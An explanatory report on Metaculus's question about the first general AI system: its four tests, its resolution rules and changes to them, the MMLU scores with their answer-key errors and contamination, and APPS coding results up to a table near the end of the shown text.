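# The four tests in Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, and where each stood at the end of 2026

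## What does the question require, and how would it resolve?

Metaculus is a website, open to the public since 2015, where people submit probability forecasts about future events. Every question has written resolution criteria, which are the conditions under which Metaculus settles, or "resolves", the question. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the founders, wanted a way to pool what many people know about questions too large for any one of them. His example, which Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* quotes, was the chance that the United States becomes engaged in a nuclear war.

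Metaculus question 5121, now titled "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", dates from 23 August 2020. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with the breadth of human ability. Researchers don't agree on a more precise definition, but a forecasting question needs one so that people can tell when the event has happened. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question, required a single AI system to pass four tests: a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, the assembly of a model car by a robot, an exam in dozens of academic subjects, and a set of programming problems. An older question, number 3479, concerns the first "weakly general" system and has easier tests. Below, 5121 is called the strong question and 3479 the weak question.

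The choice of tests makes a large difference to the forecast. According to Transpolitica, the Metaculus community's forecasts in June 2022 were October 2028 for the weak question and April 2038 for the strong one, a gap of nine and a half years. The two groups of forecasters were not identical, with 497 on the weak question and 239 on the strong one.

A single date, as in "Metaculus predicts AGI in 2030", leaves out the spread of the forecast. Each forecaster submits a probability distribution over dates, and Metaculus combines these into one community forecast, which it usually reports as a median and two quartiles. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), as it stood in February 2025 with 1,499 forecasters, the median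 was 4 April 2030 and the quartiles were 10 October 2026 and 18 April 2038. The distribution is lopsided, with the lower quartile three and a half years before the median and the upper quartile eight years after it. The community also gave 1.7% to dates after the end of 2199, which is where a forecaster who expects no such system ever has to put the probability.

### The four tests

Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions, runs a mirror of the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which prints the criteria in full. All four tests must be "completable by at least some humans", but no single person has to be able to do all four, and probably few could.

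**The conversation.** The system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a machine and with people, without seeing any of them, and tries to tell which is which. In Barnett's version, the participants can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. "Adversarial" means that judges are told to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the machine. Passing this test once, or one "sufficiently similar", is enough, so long as Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

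Barnett set no pass mark here, neither a minimum number of judges nor a share of them that the machine has to fool. The requirement that the system "reliably" pass is also in some tension with the rule that a single demonstration counts as proof. In practice, the resolution would depend mostly on the administrators' opinion of one event.

The system needs "general robotic capabilities", which it must show by autonomously assembling a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car of the late 1970s, or an equivalent kit. It must work from instructions that a human could read. Whoever runs the test may equip it with "appropriate actuators", meaning the motors, arms and grippers through which a robot acts. The criterion is therefore about the software that controls the robot, and the developers need not build the robot themselves. However, a system that knew what to do could still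 fail because nobody had made a robotic hand precise enough, and the criteria make no allowance for that.

The assembly test has no time limit, and one success is enough, however many failures came before it. The question doesn't define "satisfactorily" by, for example, setting a tolerance or a number of parts that may be missing. Barnett named the administrators as judges of the conversation test but named nobody to judge the assembly.

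For the exam, the system must reach 90% mean accuracy "across all tasks" in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The dataset is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the "tasks" are the subjects. Read literally, the criterion means averaging the 57 subject accuracies, so a subject with a hundred questions counts as much as one with fifteen hundred. Older copies of the criteria also require at least 75% accuracy in every subject, but that condition no longer appears.

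To pass the programming test, the system needs a "top-1 strict accuracy" of at least 90.0% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues. APPS sorts its problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. Strict accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test case.

"Top-1" means that the model's one submitted program has to be right. The criteria contrast this with top-k accuracy, where the model writes k programs and the best of them counts. If a model solves each problem on a single try with probability 0.6, and its tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. That model would miss Barnett's threshold by thirty points under top-1 scoring and clear it easily under top-5. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so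 the actual gain would be smaller. A published APPS score can't be used for this question unless it is clear how many tries the model had.

The strong question has no rule against a model having seen the problems and answers from its exam test (MMLU) or programming test (APPS) in training. The weak question does have a training-data rule for its mathematics test, which requires that the system saw fewer than ten SAT exams (the American college-entrance test) in training. A strict judge might still discount an MMLU or APPS score from a model that had seen the answers, but the written criteria don't require this.

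### One system, not four

All four results have to come from "a single unified software system". The question would not resolve if a chat model passed three of the tests and a separate robot built the car, even if one company owned both.

Barnett explained that a "unified" system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or "verbally report its progress and identify objects during model assembly". He meant this to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above", not to add a test of introspection. The weak question has almost the same clause, according to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*.

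The likely cases are hard to classify. One example is a large language model that reads the car's instructions, chooses the next step and passes commands to a separate neural network that moves the arms. The language model could report progress and name the parts. The movement network could do neither, and it is certainly a sub-system. On the most natural reading of the clause, whether the pair counts as one system depends much more on whether its parts are specialised to the four tests than on how many networks it contains. If the movement network could also fold laundry and wire a plug, the pair looks like "a single system applicable to many problems". If its developers trained it on Ferrari kits and little else, the pair looks cobbled together. People could reasonably disagree with this reading, and nothing in the criteria would settle the matter.

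A smaller difficulty is that developers update their models every few months, and the text does not define when an update becomes a new system. If a spring version passed the exam and the autumn version built the car, a careful judge would presumably want the autumn version to take the exam too. If the system was otherwise improving, it should pass easily.

The clause also means that a system qualifies only when it has met all four tests, in any order, and the question is about the first system to do so. The test that systems are expected to meet last therefore sets the earliest possible date.

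### Three routes to a resolution, and the date that counts

The question resolves by whichever of three things happens first: a demonstration, a statement by developers, or a committee vote.

The most straightforward way for the question to resolve is a direct demonstration that a single system meets "ALL of the above criteria" (Barnett's capitals). The four results must belong to the same system, but they need not come on the same day or from one laboratory's experiment.

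The question also resolves on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet the criteria, in which case nobody has to run the tests in public, or at all. Promises about the next model don't count. The statement must cover all four tests, so a company that announced AGI by its own definition would not resolve the question, and neither would a statement that covered the conversation, the exam and the programming but left out the car. Barnett named no one to decide what is credible, so Metaculus would presumably decide.

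Barnett, who wrote the question, sits on the committee with two AI experts whom he chooses "in good faith", and a majority decides. On the weak question, the same committee rules only "in case of contention" over whether a system qualifies. On the strong question, its vote is one of three ways to resolve it, and no dispute has to arise first. Barnett and one expert could therefore resolve the strong question by judging that a system can do all four things, before it has tried to assemble the Ferrari model.

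The question could therefore resolve without a robot building a car, contrary to a common view. The committee cannot waive the car criterion, and its members would have to believe that the system could build the car. But strong indirect evidence could be enough, for instance if the system had assembled many comparable objects. The phrases "or the equivalent of a" and "sufficiently similar demonstration" in the criterion also support this reading. A demonstration, a developer or two of the three committee members must make a convincing case that the system has the ability, and building the literal kit is one of several ways to do so.

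Forecasters are scored against the day on which the public could first learn of the system and what it can do, from a paper, a press release, a talk or something similar, even if the judgement that the system qualifies comes much later. For example, if a laboratory publishes a report on a system in March 2028, and the committee decides in December 2029 that the system had met all four tests, the answer is March 2028. Anyone who spent 2029 forecasting dates in the 2030s would have been forecasting an event that had already happened. The forecasting scale begins in 2020, so it allows for dates in the past.

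A company might release a general model and publish its exam and programming scores, and a year later an outside group might connect the same model, unaltered, to a pair of robot arms and have it build the car. The question could then resolve to either the release date or the date of the robot's success. The later date seems the better reading, since the rule refers to the system "and its capabilities" and no one had described the robotic ability before then. But the text ties the date to a report on the system and does not plainly require that report to cover all four abilities, which supports the release date. The year's difference could change which forecasters did well.

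### How the criteria have changed

The criteria just described cannot be the ones the question opened with in August 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU a few weeks later, in September 2020, and APPS appeared in May 2021. The text also specifies a "circa-2021" car kit. By June 2022, Transpolitica had quoted all four tests in the form that Manifold's mirror still has. The APPS programming test must therefore have been added between May 2021 and June 2022. The MMLU exam could have been added earlier, in a separate edit.

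The question's original tests are uncertain, but it was meant as a stricter counterpart to Metaculus's question on weak AGI. The web address of *When will the first general AI system be devised* still contains "stronger operationalization", the end of an earlier title. In 2022 Transpolitica referred to the question by another title, "Date of Artificial General Intelligence". The present title uses "general AI system" instead of AGI, though people who cite the forecast generally still use the older term.

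For at least the first nine months, before the question was rewritten, forecasters worked from different conditions, so changes in the community median across that period may reflect the new wording as well as new opinions about AI.

A later edit made the exam easier by removing the minimum score for each subject. The text that Transpolitica quoted in 2022 required at least 75% accuracy in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% mean. Longterm Wiki's two stored copies of the Metaculus page, *Metaculus Question* from 26 February 2026 and *Metaculus AGI Question* from 15 March 2026, require only the 90% mean. A system that scores 91% in 56 subjects and 60% in the remaining one has a mean of 90.5%, so it would meet the 2026 criterion but fail the 2022 one.

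The floor was removed at some point between June 2022 and February 2026, but it is unclear exactly when or why. In the 2026 copies, the link for the Ferrari kit leads to an Internet Archive capture, dated 9 January 2025, of a page of assembly guides from the publisher De Agostini. Someone must therefore have edited the criteria on or after that day, perhaps only to repair a dead link. The same edit may have removed the floor, but there is no evidence that it did.

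Removing the 75% floor can only make the resolution date earlier or leave it unchanged, because every system that met the old criteria also meets the new ones. If another test is the last one a system passes, the change doesn't affect the date. Manifold's mirror is supposed to resolve "according to the same criteria" as the Metaculus question, but the criteria printed there still include the floor. A system like the one in the example above would meet Metaculus's criteria but fail the ones printed on Manifold.

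The Manifold mirror also differs in its headline number. Its "expected" date, at one point 2036.38 (about May 2036), is a mean, while Metaculus shows a median. A long tail of late dates pulls a mean later but hardly moves a median, so the two figures could differ by years even if everyone on both sites held the same beliefs.

Metaculus has also shortened the question's date range. In February 2025 the question was due to close on 24 December 2199, and forecasters could spread their probability over the whole period until then. On the copies from February and March 2026, the range ends in 2079, so someone who expects the system in 2150 must now put that probability in the same open-ended region as someone who expects it never to arrive. The change doesn't affect the median and quartiles as long as less than a quarter of the probability lies beyond the end of the range. However, the reported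 share beyond the limit can't be compared across the two versions. If a later figure for the years after 2079 were higher than the earlier 1.7% for the years after 2199, that would not show that forecasters had become more doubtful.

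## Has any system met the expert question-answering test?

Of the four tests, the exam is the easiest to check, because developers have published scores on it for years. It uses a dataset called MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 questions on the 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and exercises for readers of Oxford University Press books. A little over 14,000 of the questions form the test set used to score models, with at least 100 for each subject. The rest are for preparation, for instance as solved examples to show a model.

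Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. In one high-school mathematics question about invented units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps, 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the test-taker must convert 42 baps into daps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps. Other questions depend more on knowledge. In one from professional medicine, a patient has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify which damaged vessel explains it.

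Barnett's pass mark of 90% is almost the same as the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues roughly estimate for human experts. They took the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the exams the questions came from (about 87% for the medical licensing exam), and made an educated guess where they had no data. The estimate therefore describes a different expert for each subject, and no single person would come near it on all 57. People the researchers recruited through Amazon's online work marketplace scored 34.5%.

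### Which average?

Read literally, the criterion requires averaging the 57 subject scores. That average can differ from the share of all questions answered correctly, which is what "accuracy" usually means, because the subjects have different numbers of questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, reports that professional law has 1,534 of the 14,042 test questions, or about 11%, while ten subjects have exactly 100 each.

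Suppose a model scores 92% in 56 subjects and 70% in professional law. The average of its subject scores is (56 × 92 + 70) / 57, or 91.6%, which passes. But because professional law has so many questions, the model answers only 89.6% of all questions correctly, which fails. A poor score in virology, which has 166 questions, would instead lower the average of subject scores more than the share of questions answered correctly.

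Hendrycks and colleagues call their own figures "average weighted accuracy", which suggests the share of all questions answered correctly. Google and OpenAI give a single MMLU score in their headline tables without saying how they averaged it. For recent models, the literal reading, which counts every subject equally, is probably easier to satisfy by perhaps a point or two, because professional law is both the largest subject and one of the weakest. The ten leading models that Gema and colleagues tabulated in 2024 scored between 64% and 75% in it. The other large subjects could narrow or reverse the gap, though, and checking that would require the subject scores.

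### The scores

No system was close to passing in 2020. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored 43.9%, with subject scores ranging from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. A smaller model, UnifiedQA, did better, at 48.9%, because its developers had trained it on other question-and-answer datasets. By March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 86.4%.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 got these scores with few-shot prompting. The prompt contains up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question. The model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, and it writes out no reasoning. The first claims of scores above 90% depended on a different prompting method.

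In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra with a score of 90.04% on MMLU, and its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the model as the first to reach human-expert performance on that test. For each question, the model wrote out 32 separate chains of reasoning. If enough of them agreed, their common answer counted; otherwise the procedure used the answer the model gave directly, without reasoning. Google's researchers set the required level of agreement using the validation questions, which are separate from the test set.

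With ordinary five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google also ran GPT-4 with the 32-chain procedure and got 87.29%. The procedure raised Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points and GPT-4's by less than one, so which model scored higher depended on the method.

The strong question's criteria don't rule out a score obtained by this kind of vote. Barnett's "top-1" rule applies only to the programming test, and the vote arguably satisfies it anyway, since the procedure settles on one answer per question before anyone checks the answer key. The narrow margin is a harder problem. If 90.04% is the share of questions answered correctly, Gemini Ultra cleared the bar by about six questions out of 14,042, and the average of its subject scores could easily have been below the bar.

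Microsoft responded the same month with *Steering at the Frontier*, which reports results for GPT-4 on the benchmarks Google had chosen for Gemini Ultra. The company used a modified form of Medprompt, a prompting method it had first designed for medical questions. It claimed the highest score yet on the complete MMLU, which McKay, in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques to Push the Boundaries of Frontier AI*, put at 90.10%. That is again only slightly above 90%, by about fourteen questions. Microsoft's researchers needed only a couple of days for this, which suggests that more work on prompting could have raised either model's score a little further.

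Models passed 90% without elaborate prompting in 2024. OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public set of testing code and results, gives the model plain instructions and no solved examples, and the model reasons its way to one answer. Tested this way, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 88.7%. In September 2024 o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 90.8%. The full o1 scored 91.8% in December, and o3 scored 92.9% in April 2025, or 93.3% on its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.5 (90.8%) and GPT-4.1 (90.2%), neither of which was trained to reason at length, also passed 90% in early 2025. The same table lists Gemini Ultra at 83.7%, its five-shot score.

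OpenAI stopped adding new models to its table in July 2025, and the record after that is less complete. LLM Reference's *Benchmark Leaderboard* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, at 90.1% with five-shot prompting, and credits the figure to the developer. LLM Stats, in a list updated in June 2026, has Sarvam-105B at 90.6% and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B at 90.0%. Both sites collect numbers from elsewhere and deserve some caution. For example, LLM Reference lists the same 88.7% for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while OpenAI's table lists 86.8%, 88.3% and 87.2%.

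| Date | System | Score | How it answered | Source | Is the mean 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Up to five examples, no reasoning | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Sep 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | No examples, trained on other question sets | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Five examples | *Gemini* | No |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | Five examples | *Gemini* | No |
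| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.04% | Vote among 32 chains of reasoning | *Gemini* | Depends on the average |
| Dec 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.10% | Elaborate prompting | McKay | Depends on the average |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview | 90.8% | One reasoned answer, no examples | OpenAI | Probably, on either average |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 91.8% | One reasoned answer, no examples | OpenAI | Very probably, on either |
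| Apr 2025 | o3, highest setting | 93.3% | One reasoned answer, no examples | OpenAI | Yes, on any plausible reading |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.1% | Five examples | LLM Reference | Depends on the average |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the testing conditions vary. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes an attempt to test many models on all 57 subjects under the same conditions. The prompts still had to differ between models, partly because some developers' interfaces reject prompts that don't follow their own format. Another Stanford leaderboard, HELM Lite, reports an "MMLU" score based on only five of the subjects, so that score can't be used for the Metaculus criterion.

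### The errors in the answer key

A model can also lose points for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. Gema and colleagues had fourteen annotators check 5,700 questions, a random 100 from each subject. For each question, an annotator checked, in order, whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. The annotators traced questions to their original sources where possible.

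"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU have some fault. Only 1.42% have a wrong answer key, while 1.54% have more than one correct option, 0.62% have none, and about 2.9% are unclear. Some of the faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, the second half of a question that ran over several lines in its source could end up as option A, and the original option D was lost. In formal logic, one key marks a formula as correct and the same formula without its redundant brackets as wrong.

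Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a dataset of the answers that 71 models gave to nearly 14,000 MMLU questions. On one of its sample questions, about a state's election law for new candidates, none of the models chose the answer marked correct. The question might simply be hard, but a wrong answer key or missing text seems more likely.

A system can still reach 90% despite these errors. One that always knew the right answer would lose at least 1.4 points, for the wrong answer keys, and at most the full 6.5, so it would score between 93.5% and 98.6%. o3's 93.3% is just below that range. At this level, a one-point difference could reflect luck on the faulty questions as easily as knowledge, and MMLU is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems.

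The errors are also concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions had a fault, and in 33 of them the answer key was wrong. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25 (21 of them with a wrong key) and professional law 18. Nine subjects had no faulty questions. The annotators sometimes disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67 in virology and 0.92 in college chemistry. The figures for individual subjects are therefore estimates, but virology's answer key clearly has many errors.

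### What the 75% floor would have done

Errors in the virology answer key can have little effect on an average over 57 subjects, but the older Metaculus criteria required at least 75% in each subject, including virology.

A system that gave the true answer to every virology question would get no credit on the 33 sampled questions with a wrong key. Even with full credit on the 24 questions with other faults, it would score 67 out of 100 and fail. Gema and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 of the subject's 166 questions, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. Allowing for simple sampling error, the share of wrong keys in the whole subject is roughly 27% to 39%. The ceiling for a system that is always right would then be between 61% and 73%, still below the floor. To pass, a system would have to match the key's wrong answers on a fair number of questions.

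College chemistry is less extreme. It has 100 test questions and the annotators checked all of them, so there is no sampling error. A perfect chemist would get the 75 sound questions right, which is just enough to pass, and could gain up to four more points from questions that are unclear or have no correct option. Anyone who missed one sound question would need a lucky answer on one of those four to pass.

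None of the ten leading models of 2024 reached the required minimum score. They scored between 55% and 60% in virology and between 53% and 65% in college chemistry. On the virology questions without errors, the same models scored between 86% and 93%, so a faulty answer key was most of the reason they failed in that subject. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked sixteenth on the full set of virology questions and tied for first on those without errors.

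Errors in the answer key explain only some of the low scores. In professional law, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of the ten models to reach 75%, both on the full set of questions and on the sound ones alone, where most of the others scored between 61% and 72%. In college chemistry, the models scored between 64% and 76% even after the faulty questions were removed. In 2024, models would have missed the 75% floor because of real weaknesses as well as faulty questions.

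The scores on sound questions are approximate, because some pairs of figures in the audit's table are inconsistent. For instance, the table gives GPT-4 Turbo 76% on the 75 sound college chemistry questions, which is 57 correct answers, but 53% on all 100 questions, which is only 53. Perhaps the two columns come from different runs. This doesn't affect the failures on the full sets of questions.

No published breakdown by subject seems to show whether o1, o3 or any newer model cleared the floor. Their law and chemistry scores have probably risen because reasoning has improved so much, but knowing more doesn't help in virology. That was a good reason to remove the floor from the Metaculus question, whether or not it was the actual reason.

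### Contamination

If a system did score 80% in virology, it would probably have seen the answer key during training. The presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which is where MMLU's questions came from, and anyone has been able to download the complete set with answers since 2020.

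Even modest contamination could decide whether a model close to the 90% pass mark passes. If a model has memorised the keyed answers to a share c of the questions and has accuracy a on the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)a. A model that would get 86% unaided reaches 90% if it has memorised about 29% of the answers, and one that would get 89% needs to have memorised only about 9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the test questions. A memorised question should be easy to predict word for word, so if memorisation explained the good scores, GPT-3 should have done best in the subjects whose questions it found most predictable. Instead, it tended to do worse in those subjects, with correlations between predictability and accuracy of −0.43 without solved examples and −0.56 with them. They also noted that most of their sources printed questions and answers on separate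 pages. This is fair evidence about GPT-3, but it doesn't apply to models built after the dataset's release.

A small amount of training on material similar to a test's questions can raise a model's score, as Google's Gemini report illustrates. The researchers searched for evaluation data and removed it before training, then checked again afterwards, and still decided not to report one benchmark because of problems they found. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on extracts from websites that corresponded to the benchmark's training questions. The extracts contained material similar to the separate validation questions, but not the questions themselves. The model's accuracy on the validation questions was then 96.0%, against 87.8% in the report's main table. The two figures also differ in the number of solved examples in the prompt,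 so the extra training may not account for the whole difference.

Gema and colleagues saw possible signs of memorisation in MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, which the researchers thought shouldn't happen unless the models had learned the answer key. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the faulty questions in those two subjects (11 of 18 in law, 9 of 13 in formal logic) have several correct options. A model that picks a defensible option will often match the key without having seen it. Virology and college chemistry, where many of the keyed answers are plainly wrong, would be a better place to look for memorised answers.

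There is some evidence that the rise above 90% was mostly genuine. Between GPT-4o in August 2024 and o1-preview a month later, OpenAI's MMLU score rose by two points, while its score on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions written by specialists, rose from 53.1% to 73.3%. According to LLM Stats, experts with doctorates score about 65% on GPQA. Memorising more of MMLU wouldn't have improved a model's score on a different exam. GPQA could be contaminated too, but the jump coincided with a new way of training models to reason, and the reasoning more easily explains a gain of that size.

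The strong question has no rule against contamination on this exam, so the doubt matters mainly to someone who wants to infer expert knowledge from the score.

### When was the test met?

Under the current wording, the best answer is that o1-preview met the test in September 2024. It scored 90.8% with a single answer to each question and no special prompting, passing the threshold by about 110 questions. Someone who accepts any prompting method and interprets Google's figure generously could choose December 2023. Someone concerned about which average OpenAI used could choose o1 in December 2024 or, at the latest, o3 in April 2025.

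One system has to meet all four tests, so a future candidate would have to take the exam itself. Open-weight models now score around 90%, so a system strong enough to be a serious candidate on the other tests should have little trouble with this one. Running the 14,000 multiple-choice questions is also cheap.

There is no evidence that any system has met the test under the old wording, which included the 75% floor. Even a system that knew virology perfectly would probably fail, because a few dozen of the answer keys are bad. The floor no longer matters on Metaculus, but it remains in Manifold's criteria. If anyone enforced it there, a system could pass the other three tests and still not qualify.

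## Has any system met the interview-level coding test?

The programming test has the same 90% pass mark as the exam, but far fewer published scores. The highest score on APPS's interview-level problems that can be traced to a paper is 77.5%, from a system that runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Nobody seems to have published an interview-level score for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, which would probably do much better.

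### What APPS contains

The Automated Programming Progress Standard (APPS) is a collection of 10,000 programming problems. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues took the problems from seven websites where programmers practise and compete, including Codeforces, Kattis, AtCoder and LeetCode (*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, 2021). They removed near-duplicates and problems that depended on a picture, and split the collection evenly into problems for training models and problems for testing them.

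"Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS" sorts its problems into three levels using each website's difficulty ratings. On Kattis, for example, problems rated below 3 are introductory, those rated 3 to 5 are interview-level, and those rated higher are competition-level. A typical introductory problem is counting the vowels in a word. Interview-level problems resemble technical job interview questions and often involve structures such as trees and graphs, while competition-level problems are like those in the hardest school and university contests. The test set has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview-level and 1,000 competition-level problems, so Barnett's 90% threshold means solving at least 2,700 of the interview-level problems.

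Some interview-level problems are short puzzles. In one, Mahmoud and Ehab take turns subtracting from a number n. Mahmoud goes first and may subtract only even numbers, Ehab may subtract only odd ones, and a player who can't move loses. If n is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and wins. If n is odd, Mahmoud either can't move or leaves an odd number, which Ehab subtracts in full to win. The program therefore only has to check whether n is even.

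Another problem appears in Inspect Evals' *APPS*, part of a public collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, a year is "lucky" if it has at most one non-zero digit, and the program must print the number of years from a given year to the next lucky one. For 201 the answer is 99, because the next lucky year is 300. A program that checks one year at a time gets this right, but the input can be as large as a billion, and in the worst case that takes a billion steps.

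The hidden test cases are meant to catch programs of this kind. The model sees the problem's text, which usually includes an example or two, and writes a Python program. The grading code then runs the program on inputs the model has not seen and compares each output with a stored answer. Problems in the test set have 21.2 test cases on average.

### Strict accuracy, partial credit and repeated attempts

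Hendrycks and colleagues score programs in two ways. The "test case average" is the share of test cases that a program passes, averaged over all problems. Strict accuracy, the measure in Barnett's criterion, is the share of problems whose programs pass every test case.

Suppose a model writes one program for each of four problems, with ten test cases each, and the programs pass 10, 9, 9 and 4 of them. The test case average is 80%, but only one program is fully correct, so the strict top-1 accuracy, which Barnett's criterion uses, is 25%. If the model writes five programs for each problem, and a later one passes every test on the two problems where the first passed nine, the strict top-5 accuracy is 75%.

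GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, passed 9.85% of the interview-level test cases on average but solved only 0.57% of the problems. Part of this gap is due to luck. If every answer to a problem is either "YES" or "NO", a program that always prints "YES" will pass about half of the test cases.

Results for many attempts can look even better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual formula. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them are right, the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the n is right is

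1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. In the book's example, 15 of 200 programs are right. The formula then gives 7.5% for one attempt, about 55% for ten and more than 99.9% for a hundred.

These scores assume that someone with the hidden test cases picks out the correct program. A model can instead write many drafts, run them on the examples in the problem's text, and submit the one that does best. This produces a single submission without using the hidden test cases, so it seems to satisfy the top-1 rule. Most of the better APPS results come from some version of this method.

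### The published scores

In 2021 the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved 0.70% of the interview-level problems, or about 21 of 3,000. It was a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on APPS's own training problems, and its score rose to 1.03% with five attempts per problem. GPT-3 solved only one, a problem about a game between Mahmoud and Ehab, and the researchers suspected that it had memorised the solution or guessed.

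OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on public code, followed two months later. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports only its strict accuracy, with separate scores for raw attempts and for programs that were filtered first. According to OpenCodePapers' *Code Generation on APPS*, a ranking of published results, Codex solved 0.14% of the interview-level problems with one raw attempt. Wizwand's *Code Generation on APPS Interview* lists 2.64%, which is probably the filtered score. Wizwand's figure rises to 5.78% if programs that ran out of time also count, so more than half of the programs in the higher figure were too slow.

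The same method improved when models began to write their own test cases. In CodeT, a 2022 system, a later Codex model wrote both programs and tests and used the tests to choose a program. HyperAI's *Code Generation On Apps* lists CodeT's interview-level score as 14.3%.

GPT-4's score depends heavily on the setup. Inspect Evals cites a score of 13.75% from a paper that doesn't specify the version of GPT-4 or the prompt. In Inspect Evals' own run, the June 2023 version solved 30% of 50 randomly chosen problems (95% confidence interval 17% to 43%). Inspect Evals also notes that Greenblatt and colleagues got 54% from the same version, and suggests that their much more elaborate procedure explains the difference.

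LPW ranks first in Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*, an archive of results, and MoTCoder-32B ranks second at 44.49%. LPW, a method from *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024), has GPT-4o plan a solution before it writes and corrects the code. LPW scored 65.2%, compared with 43.5% for GPT-4o alone and 52.2% for LDB, a rival method.

These three scores almost certainly come from a small sample, because they correspond exactly to 30, 20 and 24 problems out of 46, and the competition-level scores also fit 46 problems. With so few problems, the margin of error on LPW's 65.2% is about 14 points either way. The problems in the sample also have only about five hidden test cases each, compared with 21.2 in the full test set, so a wrong program is more likely to pass. Even so, on around 10% of the APPS problems, the programs from LPW and LDB passed the visible examples but failed a hidden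 test case.

Papers commonly test on a sample of the problems. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) uses 180 interview-level problems because of the cost of running the full set, and cites four earlier papers that did something similar.

The highest traceable score, 77.5% of interview-level problems solved, dates from March 2026. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported it in *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework*, for a system using GPT-4o as the underlying model. One part of the system plans the work and writes test cases, another writes a batch of programs, and an evaluator scores both the programs and the tests. A test gains weight if good programs pass it and poor ones fail it. The cycle repeats until a program passes every test, up to three times by default, and the system then outputs that program.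 If the system used only its own tests and the visible examples in this run, as its general design suggests, 77.5% is a proper top-1 score.

Zeng and colleagues compare their 77.5% with the 43.5%, 52.2% and 65.2% from the earlier work. But 77.5% of 46 problems is not a whole number, so they may have used different problems or averaged several runs. This makes the gain over LPW uncertain.

All the scores in the table are strict.

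| Date | System | Score | One submission? | All 3,000 problems? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | GPT-3 | 0.03% | Yes | Yes | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| May 2021 | GPT-2, trained on APPS | 0.70% | Yes | Yes | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Jul 2021 | Codex | 0.14% | Yes | Presumably | OpenCodePapers |
| Jul 2021 | Codex, probably filtered | 2.64% | Yes, from many drafts | Presumably | Wizwand |
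| 2022 | Codex with CodeT | 14.3% | Yes, from many drafts | Unclear | HyperAI |
| Dec 2023 | GPT-4, elaborate procedure | 54% | Unclear | Unclear | Inspect Evals |
| Dec 2023 or later | MoTCoder-32B | 44.49% | Yes | Unclear | Papers With Code 2 |
| Undated | GPT-4, simple prompt | 30% | Yes | No, 50 | Inspect Evals |
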